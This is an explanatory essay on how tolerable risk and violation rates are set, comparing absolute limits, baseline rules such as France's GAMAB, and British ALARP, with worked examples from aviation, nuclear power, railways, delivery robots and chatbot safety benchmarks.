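# Setting acceptable risk levels for AI: baselines, fixed limits and reasonable practicability

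## What a tolerable violation rate is and three ways to set one

A tolerable violation rate is the highest frequency at which a system may break a stated safety requirement and still count as acceptable. Any breach of the requirement is a violation, even if no harm follows, so a driverless car running a red light at an empty junction counts. The violation rate is the number of violations divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which they could have happened. It can be expressed, for example, per million miles, per hour of operation or per thousand requests. Regulators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long used limits on how often things may go wrong. Makers of robots, driverless cars and large language models now need such limits too, but have no settled way of choosing them.

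Tolerating no violations at all is difficult because, as ISO Guide 51 acknowledges, some risk is inherent in any product. The international standards bodies publish this guide for people who write safety standards. *Risk Management Core* (2023), which tries to give automated driving a precise vocabulary of risk, applies the point to driverless cars, which carry some risk even when they behave exactly as specified because they act in open traffic. Engineers call the risk that remains once safeguards are in place the residual risk. In this usage, a system is safe when its residual risk is below an acceptable level, which somebody has to set.

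Learned systems make it harder to avoid choosing a tolerable violation rate. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. Testing also cannot show that the rate of unsafe answers is zero. If a model gives no unsafe answers in 3,000 independent trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adds that such models fail in novel and unrepeatable ways, which engineers cannot quantify as they do the failures of control and instrumentation systems. This leaves less evidence for setting a tolerable rate where one is most needed.

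### What the number has to specify

A figure such as "0.1%" means little until its author has specified the event, its severity, the unit of exposure, the population at risk and the time period.

The chatbot benchmark AILuminate shows how much hangs on the first few of these. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how the industry consortium MLCommons sends a chatbot prompts that try to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 hazard categories. A group of language models then labels each answer as violating or not, and the score is

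violation rate = (unsafe answers ÷ all answers) × 100%.

The event counted here is an unsafe answer to a single prompt, whether or not it harms anyone. The overall score gives an unsafe answer about defamation the same weight as one about indiscriminate weapons. The unit of exposure is a prompt written to provoke a violation, so a score of 1% does not mean that 1% of ordinary conversations go wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also expect that an expert who adapts the attack to a specific model would get a substantially higher rate than the score.

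Risk is a wider notion than a violation rate, because it combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. For driverless cars, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) builds it up from traffic scenarios, such as a car cutting in ahead or a pedestrian stepping out. In simplified form:

risk = sum over all scenarios of (exposure to the scenario × probability of a crash in it × severity of that crash).

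The sum covers the conditions for which the designers built the system. Two cars with the same number of crashes per mile can therefore carry different risks, if one crashes only at parking speed. A component's failure rate can also differ from the whole machine's. A car can avoid a pedestrian that its camera's image classifier misses, because it has other sensors and many chances to look again. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that an earlier survey of safety requirements for learned components did not cover how to derive them from the whole system's safety objectives.

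The remaining choices can make a limit look stricter or looser without changing anyone's safety. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. The industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: flying debris, toxic release and blast. It later moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total had only gone from 90 to 100, but a reader comparing 30 with 100 would think the rules had become about three times looser.

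Period and place work the same way. Aviation expresses risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues consider a window of 12 months, which would fit the business year but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. American nuclear rules assess the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and the risk to society within 50 miles. A company that offers a model worldwide has no such boundary, since a cyberattack can strike anywhere.

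### Three rules

A risk acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding when a risk may be accepted. In the process described in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation sets its criteria while planning, then identifies and estimates the risks, compares the estimates with the criteria, and reduces any risk that is too high until it is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the criteria in advance matters because a company that has already built a product has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable.

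Write r for the violation rate of the new system, or for its rate of harm.

**Absolute limit.** The system passes if

r ≤ c,

where c is a fixed number that does not depend on how any other system performs. The rule needs only one measurement, but c has to come from somewhere, and regulators have drawn it from other industries, from risks that people already accept, and occasionally from a calculation of costs and benefits.

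**Baseline rule.** The system passes if

r ≤ k × b, or alternatively r ≤ b + m,

where b is the rate of whatever serves as the baseline, such as human drivers or last year's model. The factor k sets how many times the baseline rate the new system may reach, and the margin m sets how much it may add. With k = 1 or m = 0, the new system must be at least as good as the old. With k = 0.5 it must be twice as good. Here b needs measuring as carefully as r, and in the same units.

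**ALARP**, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". This rule looks at safeguards one at a time. The operator must adopt each further safeguard unless

cost of the safeguard > D × value of the harm it would prevent,

where D is well above 1. The wording in British practice is that the cost must be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain, so a safeguard that costs somewhat more than it saves is still compulsory. ALARP by itself names no level of risk. Two systems with very different rates can both satisfy it, if the worse one has no affordable improvement left, and many industries therefore add a ceiling above which no argument about cost will do.

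The formula also needs a finite value for the harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for frontier AI, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and offers ALARP as a way to ease this problem. It is hard to see how ALARP could do so on its own, because if the harm is infinite, any safeguard that lowers its probability has infinite value and no cost is disproportionate. Someone has to first assign the catastrophe a finite value, or handle it under a different rule.

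The rules can coexist. Global Railway Review reports that a European railway project can compare its system with a reference system, and that explicit risk estimates can use either upper limits on the rate of dangerous technical failures or an ALARP analysis.

### GAMAB, the classic baseline rule

The best-known baseline rule comes from French railways and is called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good". The wording in French law is now "at least equivalent" (GAME). A 2017 decree requires any new guided public transport system, such as a metro or tramway, to be at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as existing systems, taking account of progress in good engineering practice and of experience in service. In the notation above, k = 1. The baseline b moves as good practice advances, so matching a tramway that met the standards of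 1990 is not enough.

The word "globally" allows a weakness in one part of the system if a strength elsewhere makes up for it. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), the guide from the French state's safety service for ropeways and guided transport, sets two limits on this. A project may not offset an increase in collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with a decrease in accidents to individuals, such as a tram striking a pedestrian. It also may not count the lives it saves by drawing people out of their cars. Roads are so much more dangerous than rails that counting those lives would let each new tramway be less safe than the last.

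To prove compliance, a project first applies binding regulations, then recognised standards. Where no suitable standard exists, it can compare its system with an existing one. In practice, projects seldom prove compliance by comparing r with b. For a whole transport system, STRMTG considers a purely numerical demonstration unsuitable because too many factors interact.

France has since extended the principle to driverless road transport. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) requires the reference system to have run for at least two years with a good record and to be a driverless road system itself, with some allowance for shared components. Requiring a good record prevents the most obvious abuse of a baseline rule, which is choosing a poor baseline. The first systems of a new kind have no reference system, so the law provides for a dedicated safety study instead.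 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving chose a baseline that is available from the start, the human driver, and the resulting requirement is called positive risk balance.

### Ratio or difference

The two forms of the baseline rule set the same limit only when m equals (k − 1) × b, so they give different limits when one rule has to cover both common and rare harms. Koessler and colleagues use the example of heart attacks and sharks. If each killed 5% more people than before, the extra heart-attack deaths would be by far the greater harm.

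Suppose that heart attacks kill 100,000 people a year in some country and sharks kill 20. A ratio rule with k = 1.05 permits 5,000 extra heart-attack deaths but only one extra shark death. A difference rule that permits 50 extra deaths a year from each cause treats the victims alike, but it allows shark deaths to rise to 3.5 times their old level while heart-attack deaths may rise by only 0.05%. If the aim is to limit harm, the rule should limit the difference, and Koessler and colleagues recommend this for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. They leave open what the baseline should be, and in particular whether it should include the AI systems already on the market.

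The ratio is useful when the question is about relative performance. AILuminate grades chatbots mostly by comparing their violation rates with a reference, which is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring small open models. A chatbot with less than half the reference's violation rate earns "Very Good", one between half and one and a half times earns "Good", and one at three times or more earns "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", uses an absolute limit, 0.1% violating answers, and no tested system met it when the benchmark came out.

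The ratio also reduces the effect of errors by the automatic evaluator, which labels many safe answers unsafe. If it mislabeled one safe answer in 200, a flawless chatbot would score 0.5%, five times the limit for "Excellent". Under the ratio, the same error also raises the reference score, so much of it cancels out, although it makes the two scores look closer than they are. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in one result can span several grades.

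The drawback is that a chatbot's grade can change even when the chatbot doesn't. If the chatbot and the reference both have a violation rate of 2%, the grade is "Good". If better small models lower the reference rate to 0.5%, the same chatbot's rate is four times the reference rate and its grade falls to "Poor".

### An invented example

This example and its figures are made up. A company wants to replace its pavement delivery robots in one city with a new model. Any contact with a pedestrian counts as a violation. The 200 new robots would travel a total of 2 million km a year and make 30 contacts per million km, or 60 a year. The old robots made 50 per million km, and the city's cap is 20.

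Two further safeguards are available. An extra sensor on every robot would cost a total of €30,000 a year and prevent 12 contacts. Constant remote supervision would cost €4 million a year and prevent 40 of the 48 contacts that would remain with the sensors in place. Most contacts cause bruises and a few cause fractures, and the city values preventing an average contact at €2,000. The city treats a safeguard's cost as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit.

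| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit, c = 20 | 30 is above 20 | Keep the robots off the pavement until the rate is 20 or lower |
| Baseline rule, k = 1 | 30 is below 50 | Deploy them as they are |
| ALARP, D = 3 | Sensor: €30,000 against a benefit of €24,000, a ratio of 1.25. Supervision: €4 million against €80,000, a ratio of 50 | Fit the sensor, skip the supervision, then deploy |

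The sensor lowers the rate to 24, which is still above the cap. Supervision would lower it to 4, at €100,000 for each contact prevented, and if the company can find nothing cheaper, it must either pay that to meet the cap or withdraw. Under the baseline rule, the company can leave out the sensor, which costs €150 per robot per year. Neither outcome is obviously right. The cap protects pedestrians whatever the company's finances, but it may also keep the old robots, with their 50 contacts, on the pavement for longer.

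The verdicts also depend on knowing r. Suppose the company only has data from a 100,000 km pilot with three contacts. The best estimate is again 30 per million km, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 88. That range includes both the cap and the old robots' rate, so the robots might pass both tests or fail both.

The choice of unit can also change whether the new model passes. If the old robots averaged 1 km per delivery and the new ones average 2 km, the old made 50 contacts per million deliveries and the new would make 60, so the new model passes per kilometre but fails per delivery. Accounting for severity can also change the result. If the new robots are heavier and one contact in 10 causes an injury, up from one in 25, injuries rise from 2 to 3 per million km even though contacts fall. None of the three calculations accounts for growth. If the company runs ten times as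 many robots over ten times the total distance, every rate and cost ratio stays the same, but contacts in the city rise from 48 to 480 a year with the sensor fitted.

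## Where fixed numerical limits come from

In the rule r ≤ c, somebody has to choose c. Industries with long experience of such limits mostly started from a rate of accidents or deaths that already existed. They decided what share of it one source of risk could account for, and sometimes divided the result among the things that could go wrong:

c = b × s ÷ n,

where b is the existing rate, s is the share and n is the number of items that split it.

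### One in a billion per flight hour

A catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is one that kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each type of catastrophic failure may have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, traces this figure to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The derivation has three steps:

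1. The British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
2. It roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷) for all such hazards together.
3. Checking that all the hazards added up to less than this proved onerous, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal part, one per billion hours (10⁻⁹).

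The authority assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions for convenience. An aircraft with 300, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk that the authority had in mind. The limit is now also being extended to aircraft that did not exist when the authority made the assumption. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, European regulators plan to apply one in a billion to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. An air taxi with only 20 catastrophic failure conditions would then have a total risk limit five times stricter than that of an airliner with 100.

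A limit of one in a billion per flight hour also permits more accidents than it seems to, because it applies to each failure condition separately. The FAA calls a failure this rare "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose a type has 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 375 million hours in total. One failure condition at the limit would occur about 0.38 times on average, which roughly fits the description. A hundred such conditions would together cause about 38 accidents. The FAA warns in its guidance that its values are not goals for the accident rate.

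Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often. The limit is about one in 10 million per flight hour for a failure that seriously injures or kills a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins.

No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a component that fails at a rate of one in 10 million per hour has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ probability of failing during a 2.5-hour flight. The accident also requires a hidden fault elsewhere, which arises at a rate of four per million hours and can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, giving it a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. The two probabilities multiply to one in a billion, but the design still does not comply, because a separate rule caps the probability of the hidden fault at one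 in 1,000. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, and a calculation is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### A thousandth of the risk people already run

American nuclear regulators took longer to settle on numbers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) records that nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island then put pressure on the commission to say how safe was safe enough.

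The proposals that followed started from different comparisons. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested an upper bound of one death per 10,000 people per year, roughly the risk of routine living, and a design target of one in 100 million, a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, proposed one in 100,000. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, so it proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same amount of nuclear electricity and a goal of fewer than two.

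The policy that the commission adopted in 1986 contains two numerical objectives. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that people near a plant already face from other accidents. Operation of the plant should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. Later guidance for new reactor designs turns the percentages into fixed figures:

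- prompt death: 0.1% of 5 in 10,000 per year = 5 in 10 million per plant-year
- death from cancer: 0.1% of 2 in 1,000 per year = 2 in a million per plant-year

The commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living or working near a plant should then have no special concern about it. It added that a larger increase would not necessarily be significant. The choice was a judgement about what ought to worry people, and the commission could have reached 0.5% or 0.05% by the same reasoning.

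The objectives have never become ordinary licensing limits. In 1990 the commission reviewed risk calculations for a sample of plants. The plants did better than the objectives required, but the commission considered the calculations too uncertain to use the objectives as licensing standards. The policy statement has not changed since 1986. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that a new licensing framework for reactors, Part 53, requires applicants to use "comprehensive risk metrics" that the commission finds acceptable. American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the commission changed its proposal on health objectives before it issued the rule. The final text refers to the objectives without making them binding, and The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticises it for leaving applicants without a clear definition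 of "safe enough".

### The healthiest age group

Railway engineers in Europe have a method called minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which compares the risk from a new railway with the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. *Railway applications*, a European guide to allocating safety requirements, lists MEM as a way of deriving a tolerable hazard rate, alongside GAMAB, which compares a new railway with existing ones.

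The conventional figure for that group is 2 deaths per 10,000 people per year. A new technical system should not noticeably increase it. The method assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows each of them one-twentieth of the total:

2 in 10,000 ÷ 20 = 1 in 100,000 deaths per person per year.

Starting from the healthiest age group makes the limit strict, because an increase in deaths that would be tiny relative to the death rate of 80-year-olds is large relative to that of 10-year-olds. The figure of 20 systems has the same role in the calculation as aviation's figure of 100 failure conditions, and is equally an assumption.

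An engineer who designs a signalling system has to convert the annual limit into an hourly rate, which depends on how long people are exposed. A commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains reaches that limit if the risk is 2 in 100 million per hour. For a driver who spends 1,500 hours a year on them, the hourly risk must be three times lower. Two engineers can therefore apply MEM correctly and get different hazard rates if one assumes the commuter's exposure and the other assumes the driver's.

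### The British bands

British regulators use two limits, unlike the methods above, which use one. For the nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For workers, the Health and Safety Executive sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the limit for the public, on whom others impose the risk. It chose this limit because it was about the highest risk that British workers ordinarily accepted.

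The upper British figure for the public is 200 times the American objective for prompt deaths, but the British figure is a ceiling that no plant may exceed, while the American commission's staff treated the objective as an aspiration. The nearest British counterpart to the American objective is the lower boundary of 1 in a million, which is only twice as high as 5 in 10 million.

### Baselines that stopped moving

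Most of these limits came from baselines. Someone measured or estimated the risk at the time, took a fraction of it, and set the result as a fixed limit.

| Limit | Existing rate (b) | Share (s) | Split among (n) | Result (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems | 1 severe accident per million flight hours | 10% | 100 failure conditions | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
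| Prompt death near a US reactor | 5 accidental deaths per 10,000 people per year | 0.1% | not split | 5 in 10 million per year |
| Cancer death near a US reactor | 2 cancer deaths per 1,000 people per year | 0.1% | not split | 2 in a million per year |
| MEM | 2 deaths per 10,000 children per year | 100% | 20 technical systems | 1 in 100,000 per year |

Fixed limits can also be based on a whole industry's record. Under European railway law, the European Commission based its first common safety targets on the existing targets and performance of national railways, so that no country's railways would become less safe.

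In effect, such a limit is a fixed-date baseline whose date is no longer stated. Flying has become much safer since the 1960s, so repeating the British derivation now with the same 10% and 100 conditions would give a stricter limit. The FAA has kept the old value because it considers the safety achieved in service, using that value together with the other design rules, still acceptable. The MEM limit would also become stricter if its users updated the death rate for children. If that rate were half as high, the limit would be 5 in a million.

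The American nuclear objectives are a percentage of other risks in the 1986 policy and a fixed number, 5 in 10 million, in later guidance. If accidental deaths of other kinds rose by 20%, the percentage would allow a reactor to cause 6 prompt deaths per 10 million people per year, while the fixed number would still allow 5.

Some limits were instead based on a tolerable number of accidents or on insurance coverage. The Atomic Industrial Forum wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected the country to have. From this it derived a limit of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for serious damage to the core. Because the tolerable number of accidents applies to all reactors together, the limit for each reactor ought to become stricter as the number of reactors grows. General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed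 a limit on property damage in line with what insurers would cover, up to about $300 million for accidents with a frequency near 1 in 100,000 per year.

Cost-benefit analysis could in principle produce a limit without any baseline, by tightening c until the next step would cost more than it gained. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered costs throughout, but it derived its numerical guidelines from the 0.1%. Its 1982 proposal valued each person-rem of radiation avoided (a unit of dose summed over everyone exposed) at $1,000, and used that price to decide how far below the guidelines a plant should go. The Atomic Industrial Forum had suggested $100, which it said was equivalent to $1 million per life saved. In 1983 the commission confined the price mainly to plants that missed one of the goals, and in 1986 it left the price out of the policy.

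Dutch flood defence shows that a fixed limit need not begin as a baseline. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a maximum yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike. Where many people and much property lie behind the dike, a cost-benefit calculation generally determines the figure. Even there, under a fixed minimum standard, nobody behind the dikes should face a risk of death by flooding above 1 in 100,000 per year. The Dutch method requires estimates of the damage from a failure and the cost of preventing it, both of which engineers can make for water and dikes.

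### What the number covers

The effect of a numerical limit depends on which risks it adds together. The American rocket launch rule limits expected public casualties per launch. It used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, but now sets a single limit of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000) for all three combined. The total barely changed, but the effect on a particular rocket can be large. A rocket with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no risk from toxic release or blast would have failed the old rule but passes the new one, because it can now have about three times as much debris risk. A rocket with a risk of 30 in a million from each hazard passes both. Like the word "globally" in GAMAB, a combined limit lets a designer make up for a weakness in one place with a strength in another.

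In railway law, the European Commission (2015) renamed its risk acceptance criteria for technical systems "harmonised design targets" to avoid confusion with criteria for the risk of operating trains and the overall risk of the railway. For example, one can infer little about the number of deaths at level crossings from the fact that a signalling computer meets its target.

The American cancer objective became stricter between its trial and final versions, although the percentage stayed at 0.1%. The trial version of 1983 averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles of a plant, and the final version reduced this to 10 miles. Most of the significant exposure would occur within 10 miles, so people farther away, who would be barely exposed, no longer lower the average.

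A simpler substitute for a limit can also turn out to be much stricter than the original. To avoid calculating deaths for every site, the commission proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It believed this guideline was within a factor of ten of its health objectives. Its staff spent several years trying to define a "large release". According to the NRC history, they concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives, and the commission let them stop working on it.

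Limits on single accidents that kill many people vary the most. Regulators usually express these limits as a curve on which the allowed frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the limits in different jurisdictions range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year, a factor of 100,000.

Part of such a gap can come from the slope of the curve. Suppose two regulators both allow an accident with 10 deaths once in 10,000 years. One requires an accident 100 times as deadly to be 100 times as rare, so it allows 1,000 deaths once in a million years. The other requires the frequency to fall with the square of the number of deaths, so it allows 1,000 deaths once in 100 million years. The second regulator considers 1,000 deaths at once much worse than 1,000 separate deaths. The American advisory committee held a mild version of this view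 and proposed raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, which makes 1,000 deaths at once count as about 4,000.

### The case for a fixed number

With a fixed limit, a company knows before it builds anything what its system has to achieve, so it cannot relax the standard to suit a finished product. Public reaction to an accident can instead push the standard to be stricter. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) observes that serious railway accidents are so rare in Europe that each one draws enormous attention from the media, politicians and law enforcement. The aftermath of an accident is therefore a poor time to decide for the first time how much risk to accept. An organisation can also adopt a baseline rule or ALARP in advance, but then it knows only the procedure, and the number its system must meet may still depend on how next year's competitors perform or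 on the price of a sensor.

A fixed limit also does not loosen when the rest of the industry becomes less safe. Under a baseline rule with a moving baseline, carelessness across the industry lowers the standard each company has to meet. But a fixed limit also stays the same when the industry gets safer, as aviation's has.

Koessler and colleagues add that fixed limits on risk can make safety spending consistent. If a company measures the danger from cyberattacks and from biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can hold both to the same level instead of spending heavily on whichever is in the news. They concede that estimating the risks would achieve this without any limit, but a company that has promised to stop at a certain level of risk has to act on its estimates. A limit also leaves engineers free to choose their safeguards, which is useful in a young field where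 today's best safeguard may soon be obsolete.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is false precision. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of nuclear regulation, compared official risk figures for pairs of similar American plants. Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee share a design and an owner, yet the original calculation put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times higher. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. If the legal limit had been between the old and new estimates for Watts Bar, the plant could have gone from illegal to legal without any physical change.

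Regulators reply that they do not treat the numbers as exact. The FAA accepts a calculated probability up to three times its limit for catastrophic failures, because at such low values the method of analysis affects the result. The American advisory committee proposed pairs of numbers, a limit and a lower goal, partly to leave room for error. Both institutions also insist on rules that need no probabilities, such as aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures and the requirement for several independent barriers around a reactor. This is a good defence of the numbers as one test among several, but it weakens the claim that a fixed limit is binding, because officials who may set aside a calculation that looks wrong could use that discretion to avoid an unwelcome result.

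Fixed limits also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A company that must show a risk is below a fixed limit can make the system safer or choose more favorable assumptions, which is usually cheaper. The Union of Concerned Scientists points to a backup shutdown system in reactors designed by General Electric, which was highly reliable according to risk assessments but much less reliable in practice. The example shows how far a calculation can differ from experience when failures are rare, though it doesn't prove that anyone deliberately lowered the figures.

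The usual remedy for a company's incentive to understate its risk is to make it defend its inputs. The FAA asks companies to justify every assumption, data source and method, and lets experience in service override the calculated result. A baseline rule would not remove the incentive, and a company could also gain by overstating the baseline. The remedy works best where experience accumulates quickly, as it does with airliners, which fly millions of hours a year and have every crash investigated. An AI developer whose worst case is a catastrophe that has never happened has no such record to correct its estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk limits for AI to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

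The deepest objection is that setting a limit requires value judgments. Someone must weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. People disagree about all three, and engineering expertise does not resolve the disagreement. General Atomic, for example, proposed two versions of one limit for the same reactors. For accidents with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a "balanced" policy would have allowed 100 eventual cancer deaths and an "emphasized" policy 0.1.

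Defenders of fixed limits answer that anyone who decides to deploy a risky system makes these judgements anyway, and that publishing a number at least lets other people dispute them. The American commission held two workshops with industry, public interest groups and universities before it proposed its objectives, then invited public comment and spent two years evaluating a trial version. Koessler and colleagues argue for the same reason that regulators have a better claim than companies to set such limits. The defenders' answer is persuasive as long as the number is presented with its derivation. People who know that one in a billion rests on a rough 10% and an assumed 100 failure conditions can dispute either figure, but those who see only the final number will probably take it for a fact about engineering.

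## As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law places a general duty on whoever creates a risk (the "duty holder") to keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 uses the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats as interchangeable with ALARP outside formal legal documents.

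### From a coal mine to three regions

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died when an underground roadway collapsed. In the passage that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes, the court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a safeguard only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner bears the burden of proof, so the safeguard is compulsory if the evidence is inconclusive. The court added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry, a point that UKOPA's pipeline industry guide, *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), repeats.

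The court did not say whether some risks are too high however much it would cost to reduce them. HSE took that up in 1992 for nuclear power stations and in 2001 for hazards in general. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the 2001 document, describes three "pure" criteria that regulators had used and finds a fault in each. A fixed limit on individual risk can push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases and excessive costs. Weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. A demand for state-of-the-art technology ignores cost altogether, and would make a furniture factory as clean as a pharmaceutical plant. HSE's framework combines all three criteria and sorts risks into three regions:

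- **Unacceptable:** the activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** people will live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, as long as the duty holder assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it from time to time.
- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is comparable to those that people regard as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually press for more.

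The upper boundary for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, seldom has any effect. In 1999/2000 the death rate in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of that limit, so the pressure to improve had to come from ALARP. An average risk below the lower boundary, 1 in a million a year, does not rule out enforcement either. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, yet HSE took enforcement action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a higher risk than the national average.

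The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) keeps the two tests separate. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains that a duty holder can have done everything reasonably practicable and still be running an unacceptable risk. A risk can also be broadly acceptable without being ALARP, for instance because the duty holder has overlooked a cheap improvement. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of the three-region framework.

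### The procedure

ONR reduces an ALARP case to two questions: what more could the duty holder do, and why shouldn't it? Answering them in full takes five steps.

1. List the possible safeguards, starting with established good practice. ONR expects the search for options to begin with the safest one and to include partial measures and combinations. Removing a hazard is better than controlling it, and engineered protection is better than instructions to staff.
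2. Estimate how much harm each safeguard would prevent, by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by its consequences. The estimate should include any new risk that the safeguard creates, such as a protective system that activates when it shouldn't.
3. Price the safeguard. The cost can include equipment, training and profit lost while the plant is shut, less any savings. If fitting the safeguard merely prolongs a planned shutdown, only the extra days count. Whether the company can afford it is irrelevant.
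4. Divide the cost by the money value of the harm prevented. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, allows the duty holder to reject the safeguard if the result exceeds the disproportion factor.
5. Vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the verdict changes, then record every option and the reason for rejecting it.

There is no formula for the disproportion factor. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. HSE's rules of thumb are factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. They date from its evidence to the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

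### A £100,000 safeguard

Suppose a guard for an industrial robot costs £100,000 and prevents an expected 0.02 deaths over the machine's life, so fitting it to 50 such robots would prevent one death on average. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is the human cost, and the rest includes lost production and healthcare.

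benefit = 0.02 × £2,264,000 = £45,280

cost ÷ benefit = £100,000 ÷ £45,280 ≈ 2.2

| Disproportion factor | Most the duty holder must spend | Verdict on the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £45,280 | Not required |
| 2 (low risk to the public) | £90,560 | Not required |
| 3 (top of the range for workers) | £135,840 | Required |
| 10 (high risk to the public) | £452,800 | Required |

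The verdict changes at a factor of 2.2, although the robot and the guard are the same in every row. If the people at risk were workers, a company that argued for a factor of 2 and an inspector who argued for 3 would both be within the rules of thumb.

The result also depends on the value of a prevented death. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, defines this as the value of a small change in the risk of death, so it is not the price of anyone's life. The guide warns that leaving it out would treat safety as worth nothing. Using the equivalent figure for road deaths, £2,411,659 according to Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, would bring the ratio down to 2.1 without changing any verdict. The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the official method invalid and proposed a much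 higher value of £8.59 million. At that value, the guard's benefit is £171,800, and even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the guard.

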